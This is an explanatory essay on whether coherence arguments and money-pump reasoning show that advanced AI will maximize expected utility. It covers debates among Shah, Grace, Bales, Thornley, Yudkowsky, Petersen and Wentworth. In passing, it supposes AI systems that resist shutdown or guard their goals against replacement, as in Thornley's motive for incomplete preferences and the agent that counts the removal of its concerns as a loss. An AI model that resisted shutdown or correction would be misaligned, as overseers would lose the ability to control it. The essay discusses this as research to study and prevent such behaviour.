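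The premise that outcomes matter to the agent is therefore a claim about training, not a theorem, and the critic's argument is a reason to believe it. Training pushes against any preference that lowers a system's score. An overwhelming preference for circular trades would lower the score on almost any task, so we can be fairly confident that a well-trained system won't have one.

The argument is weaker for preferences that don't reduce the agent's reward during training. Suppose developers reward an agent for finishing in Berkeley, and always start it in San Francisco. Training will stop it from staying put in San Francisco, but will have no direct effect on what it does in San Jose, where it might still stay put. Developers can reduce this problem by training the agent from many starting points. How it behaves in the situations they leave out still depends on how it generalizes, which the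 reward doesn't determine.

The same reward can also produce different motives. One agent might drive to Berkeley because it wants to be there, and another because it has learned to cross the Bay Bridge whenever it is in San Francisco. They get identical scores unless the bridge closes, in which case the first looks for another route but the second may not. Developers might also score how a system acts, for instance by penalizing it for driving too fast or not asking permission. Training then favors an agent that cares about its actions as well as their outcomes.

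Some people don't expect such mixed motives to last. One commenter on Shah's post suggested that if an AI system is even partly goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest. Shah thought this seemed right but said that proving it would require some assumption about the rest of the system. For example, a system that cares strongly about asking permission may count the removal of that concern as a loss, just as Gallow's agent counts the replacement of its desires as one.

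After his 2018 post, Shah came to think goal-directed AI was more likely, for a reason unrelated to coherence theorems. When he wrote the post, he doubted that large-scale reinforcement learning would be enough to produce general intelligence. He later thought it had a better chance, though he still didn't think it was clear that such training leads to goal-directed systems.

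## Grace's argument that incoherence creates pressure toward goals

The 2026 argument about reinforcement learning is a special case of a claim Grace made in March 2021. She accepts that a coherent agent could in principle behave in any way, but she thinks coherence still affects which behavior is likely. An agent with conflicting preferences loses things it values. The agent or its makers then have a reason to remove the conflict, and agents without such conflicts have a competitive advantage. Removing a conflict usually leaves an agent that wants roughly what it wanted before and pursues it more effectively. She concludes that AI systems that have preferences will tend to become more goal-directed, even though no theorem proves that they must.

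### Conflicts inside the agent

Shah could fit a utility function to any behavior because he looked only at what the agent does. Grace replies that an agent's coherence also depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce its actions. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one.

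Suppose the program wants only a good membership and more money for its owner, but weighs the two differently each time it compares them. Then it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change. It has that reason even if an observer could explain its behavior by supposing that it likes talking to the gym's sales bot.

Grace describes two couples in parked cars to show that such internal differences matter. One couple is happy there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off eventually. The twitching robot might be like either couple. If it twitches because several urges keep interrupting one another, and it can notice this and change itself, it will probably stop twitching.

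### The price of a red ball

Grace's example of reform is a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball for anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls. Suppose it has 30 blue balls and will also sell a red ball for any number in that range. A trader sells it a red ball for 15 and buys the ball back for 10, which leaves it with 25 blue balls. After four rounds it has 10 blue balls, too few to buy the red ball for 15 again.

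Grace expects such a creature to settle on a single price, such as 12. It would then refuse to pay 15 or accept 10, so the trader would gain nothing. Many stranger changes would also make it coherent, such as coming to want a particular sequence of red and blue purchases for its own sake, or losing interest in balls and wanting to ride a dolphin. But a fixed price solves the problem while leaving the creature's interests almost unchanged. Grace therefore thinks becoming coherent will rarely produce anything like the twitching robot, especially since AI systems will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks.

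Grace expects the reformed creature to be more goal-directed because it wastes less. If two people want to drive to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel, they won't get far toward either. A company has the same problem if one chief executive expands into textiles and the next cuts everything outside the main business.

Instead of adopting a fixed price, the creature could make another modest repair by keeping its range but buying red balls only for 10 blue balls or less and selling them only for 15 or more. The trader could no longer profit, but the creature still wouldn't have an exchange rate. If it has no preference between a red ball and either 10 or 15 blue balls, but prefers 15 blue balls to 10, it has a preferential gap. Once it stops making losing trades, the pressure stops, which may happen well before its preferences fit a utility function. A commenter on Grace's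 post similarly suggested that a creature might use a simple hack against one particular money pump instead of becoming coherent in general.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the inconsistent choices that Allais described, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She doesn't take this to show that the pressure on AI will be weak, because computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer. Humans may also have faced pressure toward incoherence, since hypocrisy, for example, can benefit a social animal.

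### Shah's and Ngo's replies

In the comments on Grace's post, Shah said that she had misunderstood his objection. He was objecting only to inferring goals from intelligence. He thinks the argument works if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. He questioned whether GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, cared about anything.

Grace answered by distinguishing two degrees of having goals. A system weakly has goals if a drive toward something at least sometimes affects its decisions, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments give a system with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones. Some other argument has to show that an intelligent system will have weak goals to begin with.

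Shah agreed and said this other argument was the weaker part of the case. They also agreed that the pressure probably disappears for systems with no goals, and that its strength in other systems is unknown. It might be substantial for any system with even slight goals, or it might stay weak until a system is already close to maximizing expected utility.

Part of the disagreement was about the word "imply" in Shah's title. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, suggested "entail", because people often say that evidence implies a claim when it only makes the claim more likely. Later citations of Shah's post use "entail".

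Ngo wasn't satisfied with Grace's answer. He said he didn't know what it meant for anything with weak goals to have a reason to become an expected-utility maximizer, and doubted that anyone else did, though he didn't think the claim was false. Grace wants to find preferences inside the agent, but in a footnote she suggests identifying them by whether they tend to produce actions that favor certain outcomes in many circumstances. That again defines preferences by behavior, so Ngo thinks Shah's objection still applies.

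He compared expected utility to health points in video games. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about such games, for instance that having more points is always better. People also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such a number could still be very useful. Suppose someone proved that the best way to decide which patients to treat first involved giving each a score that fell by similar amounts for similar injuries. This would be a great advance, even if nobody could define "damage". Ngo accepted that a score might help with that decision, but thought it would mislead anyone trying to design an artificial liver. He believes that people make the same mistake when they reason about AI design in terms of utilities instead of studying concepts, instincts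 and desires.

Grace's best answer to Ngo is the example of the parked cars, since we can tell that the couple is in conflict without a theory of preferences. But we can do this because we already understand people, and nobody understands the workings of an AI system that well. Ngo's objection is therefore strong against predictions that a system will become an expected-utility maximizer, but weaker against the more modest prediction that it will stop wasting something it plainly tries to get.

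### Why not become less coherent?

Grace has also asked whether an incoherent agent has more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent. The pizza customer lost a penny, but he considered each of his three swaps an improvement. It isn't obvious why he should judge the whole sequence by the lost penny and not by the improvements.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is willing to sell an apple for $1 and buy one back for $2, which leaves it a dollar poorer. By its own comparisons, it is therefore indifferent to losing a dollar. The same inconsistency affects anything else with a price. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples.

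Grace compares this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. An agent that implicitly values everything equally has no reason to prefer coherence to further confusion. She allows that the effect might sometimes be limited to one part of an agent's preferences. She also observes that slightly inconsistent people don't seem indifferent to everything and seem to become more coherent over time.

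One reply illustrates this with plates. Someone who has won five lovely plates might swap them for a set with the same five plus ten ugly ones, because spare plates are useful. She might swap that set for five ordinary plates, because their average quality is higher, and then swap the ordinary plates for the five lovely ones. If each swap costs 25 cents, she ends up with her original plates and 75 cents less. But she can also compare her position now with her position three swaps ago. She has the same plates and less money, so she stops.

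She escapes because she looks back over the whole sequence and gives weight to what she sees. An AI system that did the same would have the same reason to reform. A system that compared only two options at a time would keep cycling, and coherence theorems don't show which kind of system developers will build.

### Bales on avoiding exploitation

In the *Philosophical Studies* paper that Harris summarizes, Bales reaches a conclusion close to Grace's. He rejects the claims that money pumps justify all four VNM axioms, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and that knowing an AI system maximizes expected utility would help us predict its behavior. By "preferences" he means dispositions to choose, so he asks only whether AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, not whether it will calculate expected utility.

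Bales's objection to the claim about money pumps concerns Continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B for certain to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Suppose it also prefers A minus a penny to B. Then it prefers A minus a penny to every such gamble, so it will pay a penny to remove a chance of C, whether that chance is 10% or one in a billion. Bales calls the agent quasi-exploitable. This isn't a money pump, because the agent gets something it wants for its penny.

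He sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI to avoid this pattern. A system designed to promote well-being might consider the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad, and pay a fixed price for any reduction in its probability. Even if a swindler promised it an infinite benefit for £100, the system would consider whether it could do more good with the money elsewhere, especially since the swindler might be lying.

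Bales suggests that defenders of the argument could assume Continuity to keep their model of AI simple, or use mathematical models that don't need it. Some of these models don't need Completeness either. But models with fewer axioms may be less informative about behavior. Bales disagrees with Thornley about Completeness. He suspects that a money pump for it works when the aim is to model behavior, but he doesn't argue the point.

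The usual reason to expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation is that developers, competition and AI tools will all make systems more competent, and a competent system doesn't let others exploit it. Bales offers company boards as a counterexample. Suppose three directors are choosing among three factory sites:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
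| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose that on a board of three, two members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board then has circular preferences, although none of its members do. Many companies decide by majority vote and survive in highly competitive markets. Bales doesn't consider this decisive, but it does show that companies can survive competition despite a flaw that seldom harms them. He adds that many animals choose more consistently than people do, perhaps because people's more detailed picture of the world gives them more preferences that have to fit together.

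He then weighs the benefits of avoiding money pumps against the drawbacks. To money-pump an AI system, someone has to know its preferences and control the relevant goods. If the system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Coherent preferences also don't protect a system from fraud, threats or traders who know more about the stock market.

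Making a system consistent takes effort that could instead go into teaching it about finance. Perfect coherence is also computationally infeasible, as Yudkowsky had conceded, and even approximating it uses resources.

The most interesting drawback Bales identifies comes from the conflict, which Omohundro left unresolved, between becoming consistent and protecting one's goals. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and designs a consistent successor that ranks A above C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which makes things worse by the original system's standards.

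Bales rejects the claim about prediction because, as Shah argues, any behavior fits some utility function. He adds that specifying the utility function isn't enough, because strange beliefs could also explain almost any behavior. We would also have to assume, for example, that the system's beliefs roughly follow the evidence. Knowledge of how developers train AI could support some of these assumptions, but Harris observes that the predictions might then come entirely from the assumptions.

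A weaker version of the argument survives. Bales thinks making AI more capable will probably push it toward avoiding exploitation, mainly in situations that it often faces and in which others could actually exploit it.

### What self-modification, training and markets penalize

The pressure that Grace and Bales describe could come from the AI system itself, from training, or from the market, and each of these would penalize different things.

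A system that modifies itself will fix only what it regards as a loss. According to AI Impacts, before it fixes a problem it has to detect it, face a realistic chance of losing enough to make it a priority, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. The woman with the plates meets all these conditions, but a system with a harmless preferential gap doesn't. A system with circular preferences may notice its losses but object to every available repair, as in Bales's successor example.

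Training penalizes low scores, whether or not the system prefers to avoid them. *Agency and Coherence*, a short post that describes itself as speculative, quotes an example from Yudkowsky. An agent trades five apples for something else on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. If its score depends on how many apples it has at the end, training will discourage this sequence. If developers score each trade separately, training might not penalize any of them. So training has to penalize the combined result of choices made at different times.

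It also has to penalize that result more than it rewards speed. A commenter on the post compares an agent that never slips with one that slips on 1% of its steps but takes 1% less time per step. If they race and a single slip means losing, the faster agent wins more often than not in races of up to 68 steps, since 0.99⁶⁸ is about 0.505. The careful agent has the advantage only in longer races.

A system that trains alone meets only the traps its environment happens to contain, while rivals would look for its weaknesses. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* doubts that AI systems will develop fixed final goals and calls for research into which training environments and objectives favor coherence. Researchers have since begun to measure whether more capable models are more coherent.

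In a market, customers penalize AI systems that lose them money or cause them trouble. Grace imagines someone who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI system then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system is perfectly coherent, but its owner has a good reason to replace it. Customers have no such reason to replace an incoherent system whose mistakes never lose them money or cause them trouble. They select for systems that share their preferences, which favors coherence only to the extent that those preferences are coherent.

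Competition between AI systems that control their own resources would penalize incoherence more directly. Once coherent agents are common, they can seek out incoherent ones and take their resources. But this puts pressure on the losing system only if it bears its own losses. If it is spending its owner's money, it comes under pressure only when the owner notices the losses and blames the system for them.

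## Thornley's 2023 claim that there are no coherence theorems

The pressure toward coherence that Grace describes comes from losses, so it leads all the way to expected-utility maximization only if every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be made to lose something. Writers on AI risk had often cited theorems as proof that every such agent can. In February 2023, Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replied in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves this, and that anyone could have discovered this by looking up the cited theorems.

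Thornley denies that any theorem shows that an agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a strategy dominated by another available strategy. As in step 1 of the coherence argument, "liable" means only that this could happen. He doesn't dispute the VNM theorem or any of the other results, only the claim that they show this.

### What the cited results establish

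Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from choices between acts, where each act leads to a particular outcome in each possible state of the world. Suppose a woman would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if a coin lands heads. The prize is the same, so she must think rain is more likely than heads. With enough such comparisons, Savage's method yields a numerical probability of rain, and then utilities for the outcomes.

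The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, named after the mathematician Ethan Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, does without the division into acts, states and outcomes. The agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. The main condition is that if A and B can't both be true, and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks between them. If the ranking is also complete and transitive and meets some further conditions, there are probabilities P and values V such that

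V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose learning that dinner is fish is worth 4, learning that it is chicken is worth 8, and fish is three times as likely as chicken. Then learning only that dinner will be one or the other is worth 5. As with Savage's theorem, an agent that violates the conditions doesn't fit the formula, but it doesn't follow that the agent loses anything.

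Cox's theorem is about beliefs alone. It assumes, roughly, that confidence comes in degrees, that confidence in "not A" depends only on confidence in A, and that confidence in "A and B" depends only on confidence in A and confidence in B given A. With some added technical conditions, these degrees can be rescaled into probabilities. For example, a man might have a confidence of 0.25 that a coin will land heads and 0.0625 that it will land heads twice in a row. His numbers meet Cox's conditions, because their square roots are the usual probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. But if he used the unscaled numbers as betting prices, he would sell a one-dollar ticket on heads and another on tails for 25 cents each, and lose 50 cents however the coin landed. Cox's conditions don't rule this out, because they have nothing to do with betting.

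Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses. The coin example showed that someone whose degrees of belief don't add up to 1 can face such a loss. Another Dutch book argument supports conditionalization, a rule for updating beliefs, by showing that people who break the rule can face one too. For example, the rule says that after you learn it is raining, your confidence that the match is off should equal your earlier confidence that it would be off if it rained.

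Suppose an agent gives rain a 50% chance and thinks there is a 60% chance that the match will be off if it rains. When it sees rain, however, its confidence that the match is off will be only 40%. A bookmaker who knows this sells it two tickets:

- For 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the match is off, with a refund if it doesn't rain.
- For 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if it rains.

If it stays dry, the agent gets its refund on the match ticket and loses 10 cents on the rain ticket. If it rains, the agent makes 10 cents on the rain ticket but loses 20 cents on the match ticket, which the bookmaker buys back for 40 cents. Either way, the agent ends up 10 cents poorer.

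Thornley objects that both Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem deals with strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

| Result | What it establishes | Does it involve dominated strategies? | What it assumes about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNM theorem | Preferences over lotteries fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | No | The four axioms, including Completeness |
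| Savage's theorem | Preferences over acts that satisfy its axioms fit expected utility, for some probabilities and utilities | No | Complete and transitive, plus further axioms |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences over propositions that satisfy its axioms fit a probability-weighted average | No | Complete and transitive, plus further axioms |
| Dutch book for probabilities | Some set of bets guarantees a loss exactly when the agent's beliefs violate the laws of probability | Yes | Only that the agent wants money and bets in line with its beliefs |
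| Dutch book for conditionalization | Some set of bets guarantees a loss exactly when the agent updates by another rule | Yes | Only that the agent wants money and bets in line with its beliefs |
| Cox's theorem | Beliefs that meet its conditions are probabilities on some scale | No | Nothing |
| Complete class theorem | A strategy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some prior | Yes | Complete and transitive, with a utility for each result |

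To support step 1 of the coherence argument, a theorem would have to start from the premise that an agent avoids dominated strategies and derive that its preferences are complete. No theorem in the table does both. Omohundro attempted such a derivation but overlooked Completeness and Continuity.

### Theorems and money-pump arguments

Money pumps connect preferences to losses, but Thornley says the conclusion of a money-pump argument isn't a theorem, because the argument needs substantive assumptions that might be false. He says mathematicians can prove theorems without such assumptions.

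Shah objected that theorems are full of assumptions, since they usually have the form "suppose X, then Y". He thinks theorems differ from other arguments in that their proofs may use only formal rules of inference. Thornley replied that X is an antecedent, not an assumption. "If James is a bachelor, then James is unmarried" is true whether or not James is a bachelor. A money-pump argument concludes, without any such "if", that advanced AI systems will satisfy some axiom, so its conclusion is only as secure as its premises.

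Thornley is right about the logic, but I don't think it matters much whether money-pump arguments are called theorems. Anyone can turn one into a theorem by stating its premises as conditions, for instance that the agent ignores offers it has already refused. The result would be beyond dispute, but it would apply only to AI systems that meet those conditions. The VNM theorem has the same limitation, so in both cases someone has to show that real systems meet the conditions.

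Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all the VNM axioms, but it appeared too late for most of the writers Thornley criticizes to have relied on it, and Thornley argues that it wouldn't have helped them. Gustafsson assumes that the offers an agent has refused make no difference to what it is rational for the agent to choose. Predicting how advanced AI systems will behave requires a different premise, that they will in fact ignore the offers they have refused. Thornley doubts this, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being money-pumped by remembering what it has turned down.

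Gustafsson also assumes Completeness in his money pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity, as he notes early in the book. If his case for Completeness fails as a prediction, his cases for the other three axioms don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley suspects that older money pumps for those axioms fail as well, though he doesn't examine them one by one.

### Shah's small theorem

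In reply to the claim that there are no coherence theorems, Shah made one up. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y. A negative amount means that someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose nobody can pump money out of the agent, so that the amounts never add up to more than zero over a series of moves that ends where it began. Then, for any x, y and z,

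if A(x, y) > 0 and A(y, z) > 0, then A(z, x) < 0.

The proof is by contradiction. If A(z, x) were zero or more, the agent could go from x to y to z and back to x, and the total A(x, y) + A(y, z) + A(z, x) would be greater than zero. That would be a money pump, and we assumed there wasn't one.

Shah called the theorem "fairly boring" but thought it clearly drew a substantive conclusion from the absence of money pumps. Thornley agreed that it is a theorem, but not the kind he says doesn't exist. It shows only that an agent's preferences don't run in a circle. The VNM and complete class theorems need Transitivity, which doesn't follow from a lack of circles, as the example of the three cities showed.

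The same problem arises even if an agent puts a price on every swap. Suppose a tenant would pay $10 to swap apartment 1 for apartment 2, and $10 to swap apartment 2 for apartment 3, but would demand $50 for any other swap among the three. Nobody can make money by leading her in a circle, because every circle includes at least one $50 swap. As Shah's theorem requires, she wants to be paid to go from apartment 3 back to apartment 1, but she also wants to be paid to go straight from 1 to 3. If preferring one apartment to another means being willing to swap to it for free, she prefers 3 to 2 and 2 to 1 but has no preference between 3 and 1, so her preferences are neither transitive nor complete. Shah thought he had built Completeness into the theorem by giving A a value for every pair of situations, but an agent can have a price for every swap without ranking all the options.

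One commenter on Thornley's post found a way to make money from someone like her. She is first offered a free choice between apartments 1 and 3. Since she has no preference, she may take apartment 1. The commenter then sells her a swap to apartment 2, and another to apartment 3. She has now paid $20 for an apartment she could have had for free. Thornley answered that this won't work if she knows about the later offers, because she will foresee the swaps and take apartment 3 at once. If she doesn't know about them, we can blame her loss on ignorance instead of her preferences.

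That is reasonable as a claim about whether she is rational, but less so as a claim about what an AI system will do, since real systems rarely know what offers are coming. Another critic compared the assumption to saying that you can always win at chess if you know your opponent's moves. Thornley later became less confident in the assumption and allowed that there may be some reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences, but he didn't allow the same for Completeness. He also pointed out that complete preferences don't protect an agent against surprises. It can pass up a good option because it expects a better one, and still end up with a worse one.

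### Yudkowsky's attempt to complete the proof

Yudkowsky also replied that Thornley didn't seem to realize that representation theorems and coherence theorems differ. He offered to supply the missing steps. If an agent has circular preferences, he would charge it a penny for each trade around the circle. If it can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, since an agent with no preference shouldn't object. He argued that once these steps establish Transitivity and Completeness, the complete class theorem supplies the remaining ones.

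Thornley answered that the penny trades again rule out only circular preferences, and that an agent with a preferential gap may well object to a swap that would leave it with something worse than it had before. Yudkowsky compared this to pointing at a rock and saying the theorem doesn't apply because the rock has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent and what it would do. Thornley said a rock was a bad comparison because we can describe it as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. But his own example was only an outline of an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A and has no preference between either of them and B.

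Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, similarly asked for an example of a capable and useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested a system that would need too many resources to rank everything, one that copies human values along with their gaps, and one whose developers trained it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

The request is fair if the question is what advanced AI will be like, but it is irrelevant to whether a theorem exists, because a single counterexample, however artificial, refutes a claim about all agents.

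### Did anyone make the claim?

Habryka thought the title of the post was simply wrong, because the theorems exist and they bear on coherence. He compared it to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover every voting system. (Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.)

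Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* preferred Yudkowsky's looser usage, in which a coherence theorem shows that anyone who avoids defeating themselves in some sense X has some coherence property Y. Shah's small theorem would then qualify, and so would Wentworth's later *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Thornley replied that people may fill in X and Y however they like, but either no such theorem exists or it doesn't support the coherence argument. This seems right to me, though the title is needlessly provocative. Step 1 needs a particular X and Y, and nobody in the discussion produced a theorem that connects them.

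Thornley defends his definition with a long list of quotations, which vary in how well they fit it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky tells readers that if their behavior doesn't fit expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot", and credits this to a large family of theorems. That is the claim Thornley denies. In his own 2018 post, which is also on the list, Shah wrote that if you deviate from the theory, "then you must be executing a dominated strategy", but he was describing coherence arguments, not theorems. Grace and AI Impacts also refer to arguments. These writers could be right even without a theorem, but they are wrong if some agent can violate the axioms without ever following a dominated strategy. Arbital's definition of a coherence theorem is as loose as the commenter's and doesn't include the disputed claim.

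One critic said that hardly anyone on the list believes that every advanced AI must maximize expected utility. Grace had added that the damaging situations might never arise, and Yudkowsky has written that someone could, with great difficulty, design a superintelligence that consistently believes a logical falsehood. Thornley said the critic had misunderstood him. He was denying a weaker claim, that for any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility, there is at least one possible situation in which it would do worse. Grace's qualification does not contradict that claim.

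Another commenter doubted that the exceptions matter. They argued that an expected-utility maximizer given a preferential gap about something trivial, such as two shades of paint, would no longer count as a maximizer but would act almost exactly as before. Thornley accepted this, but added that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many may act very differently. How much the missing theorem matters therefore depends on how many gaps advanced systems have and what those gaps concern.

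### Where Shah and Thornley ended up

By the end of their exchange, Shah and Thornley disagreed mainly about whether anyone had made a serious mistake. Shah said that writers always lose some conditions when they put mathematics into English, and that it is unfair to criticize them for not listing every one. Thornley agreed in general, but thought a few extra words would have been enough in this case. Writers could have said that an agent with complete, transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility. He added that anyone who had this in mind probably wouldn't have cited Cox or Savage.

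Both of them accepted that version as a theorem, but its conditions don't include Continuity. The chess machine that considers its electricity bill only to break ties meets those conditions but doesn't maximize expected utility, because it violates Continuity. The complete class theorem excludes such a machine by assuming that every result has a numerical utility.

Shah would prefer that writers draw attention to the assumption he criticized in 2018, that the AI system has goals or preferences at all. Thornley agreed that the case for AI risk can't rest on coherence theorems alone, and that some plausible arguments for goal-directedness don't involve coherence.

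## Agents with incomplete preferences that cannot be money-pumped

Philosophers have proposed a money pump for Completeness. If it works, it could show that capable agents will rank all their options, even without a coherence theorem. Whether it works also matters in practice, because Thornley wants to build AI systems with incomplete preferences so that they won't resist shutdown.

### Gaps and ties

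Thornley illustrates a preferential gap with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A woman may have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg probably won't give her one. If she were indifferent, as she might be between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one would make her prefer it.

An agent can easily have gaps in its preferences if it cares about two things and has no exchange rate between them. For example, a city planner might score park designs on how good they are for wildlife and for children, and prefer one design to another only if it scores higher on both.

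| Design | Wildlife | Children |
|---|---|---|
| A: a large pond | 3 | 1 |
| A−: a smaller, fenced pond | 2 | 0 |
| B: a playground | 1 | 3 |

She prefers pond A to pond A−, but has no preference between either pond and the playground, B. Improving A to (4, 2) wouldn't give her a preference between A and B, because the playground would still be better for children.

### The money pump for Completeness

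In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against agents like the planner, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. The planner starts with A. A contractor offers to swap it for B, and if she accepts, he will offer to swap B for A−. She knows about both offers from the start. She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so her preferences allow her to accept both offers. If she does, she goes from (3, 1) to (2, 0) and loses a point on each scale, although she could have kept A.

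Unlike the pizza customer, who preferred each new slice to the one he held, she could refuse either offer without passing up anything she prefers. Decision theorists call a money pump like hers non-forcing, because her preferences don't require her to make the trades that lead to her loss.

Gustafsson thinks it still counts against her. A rational agent who sees both offers coming shouldn't give up A and end up with A−, so something must have gone wrong. But if the offers she has already refused have no bearing on what she should do next, then at the second offer she is choosing between B and A−, and either is permissible. The first swap is permissible too, since it lets her have B. If both swaps are permissible, the problem must be the gap in her preferences between A and B. An agent with complete preferences doesn't have this problem, because if she were indifferent between A and B, she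 would prefer B to A− and refuse the second swap.

### Remembering refused options

Thornley's answer is a policy he calls the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The planner turns down A when she swaps it for B. She likes A− less than A, so she refuses the second swap and keeps the playground. By her standards (1, 3) is no worse than (3, 1), so she has lost nothing.

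Thornley defends the policy by arguing that it never makes her act against her preferences. The argument assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance what offers she will get, and that she can use backward induction, which means predicting her later choices and taking them into account when making earlier ones.

Suppose the policy did force the planner to choose against her preferences. She has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. She prefers Y to Z, but the policy rules out Y because she prefers X to Y, so she has to take Z. By transitivity, she also prefers X to Z, so both remaining options are worse than X. But she could have foreseen this when she had X, and would have kept it. For example, if X is the large pond and giving it up leads only to a choice between (2, 0) and (1, −1), she never gives it up. Thornley says the proof extends easily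 to decisions with more outcomes.

The proof fails without foreknowledge. Suppose she swaps the pond for the playground, and the contractor then unexpectedly withdraws the playground and offers her only (2, 0) or (1, −1), both of which the policy forbids. Thornley would blame this loss on her ignorance, not her preferences, as with the tenant who didn't know which apartments would come up.

The policy is a form of resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson argues that this doesn't help the pizza customer, because to refuse all three offers he would have to keep mushroom when offered pineapple, which he likes more. Thornley replies that an agent with incomplete preferences never has to turn down an option it prefers, because it uses its plan only to choose between options when it prefers neither, such as the playground and the smaller pond.

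An agent that avoids the loss in this way has no reason to remove the gap in its preferences, but it must remember that it once had A. A language model with no memory of earlier conversations might swap A for B in one conversation and B for A− in the next.

### Petersen's proofs

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proves several results that cover chance events between choices, which Thornley's argument doesn't. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to.

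Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent first rules out any plan that is worse than another one still available. If several plans remain, it also avoids any that was worse than another plan available earlier. Once the planner has the playground, keeping it and swapping it for A− both pass the first step. But A− was worse than A, which was available at the start, so she keeps the playground.

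He proves that agents who follow this rule are invulnerable under three standard accounts of how to make a series of choices:

- A naive agent picks an acceptable plan at each step and may change its mind later. The proof for this agent requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward.
- A sophisticated agent works backward from its last choice. It doesn't need that restriction, but it does need the comparison with earlier plans. Petersen shows that without this comparison it can still end up with a loss.
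- A resolute agent carries out the plan it chose at the start, so it never follows a plan that was worse from that point of view.

The proofs don't require preferences to be transitive, only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. If the proofs are correct, step 1 of the coherence argument is false for agents that plan and remember in this way. They don't show that developers will build such agents, or that an agent with gaps in its preferences will adopt the rule.

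### Two people and a pizza

Wentworth used to agree that an agent with incomplete preferences needn't waste anything, and gave financial markets as an example. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later persuaded him that he was wrong. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such an agent can do better by its own standards if it commits to filling the gaps in its preferences.

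In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both of them prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So as a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings.

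Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer, which is equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, they end up with mushroom a quarter of the time, pepperoni a quarter of the time and anchovy half the time. If they instead sign a contract in which each gives up his veto, they end up with pepperoni half the time and anchovy half the time. John's average utility rises from 1.75 to 2, and David's from 2.25 to 2.5.

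The exact terms depend on how often each topping is offered. If pepperoni were offered three times as often as anchovy, David would lose too much anchovy. He could instead agree to give up his veto with a probability of only 1/3, which would keep the overall chance of anchovy at one half and still replace some of the mushroom with pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a randomized contract of this kind is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They conclude that such incomplete preferences are unstable, because the agent will always have something to gain by filling the gaps until its preferences fit a utility function.

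They present this as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David have to agree about which offers are likely. They also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This is odd for two people, but it could describe a system whose preferences a designer or a training process sets in advance.

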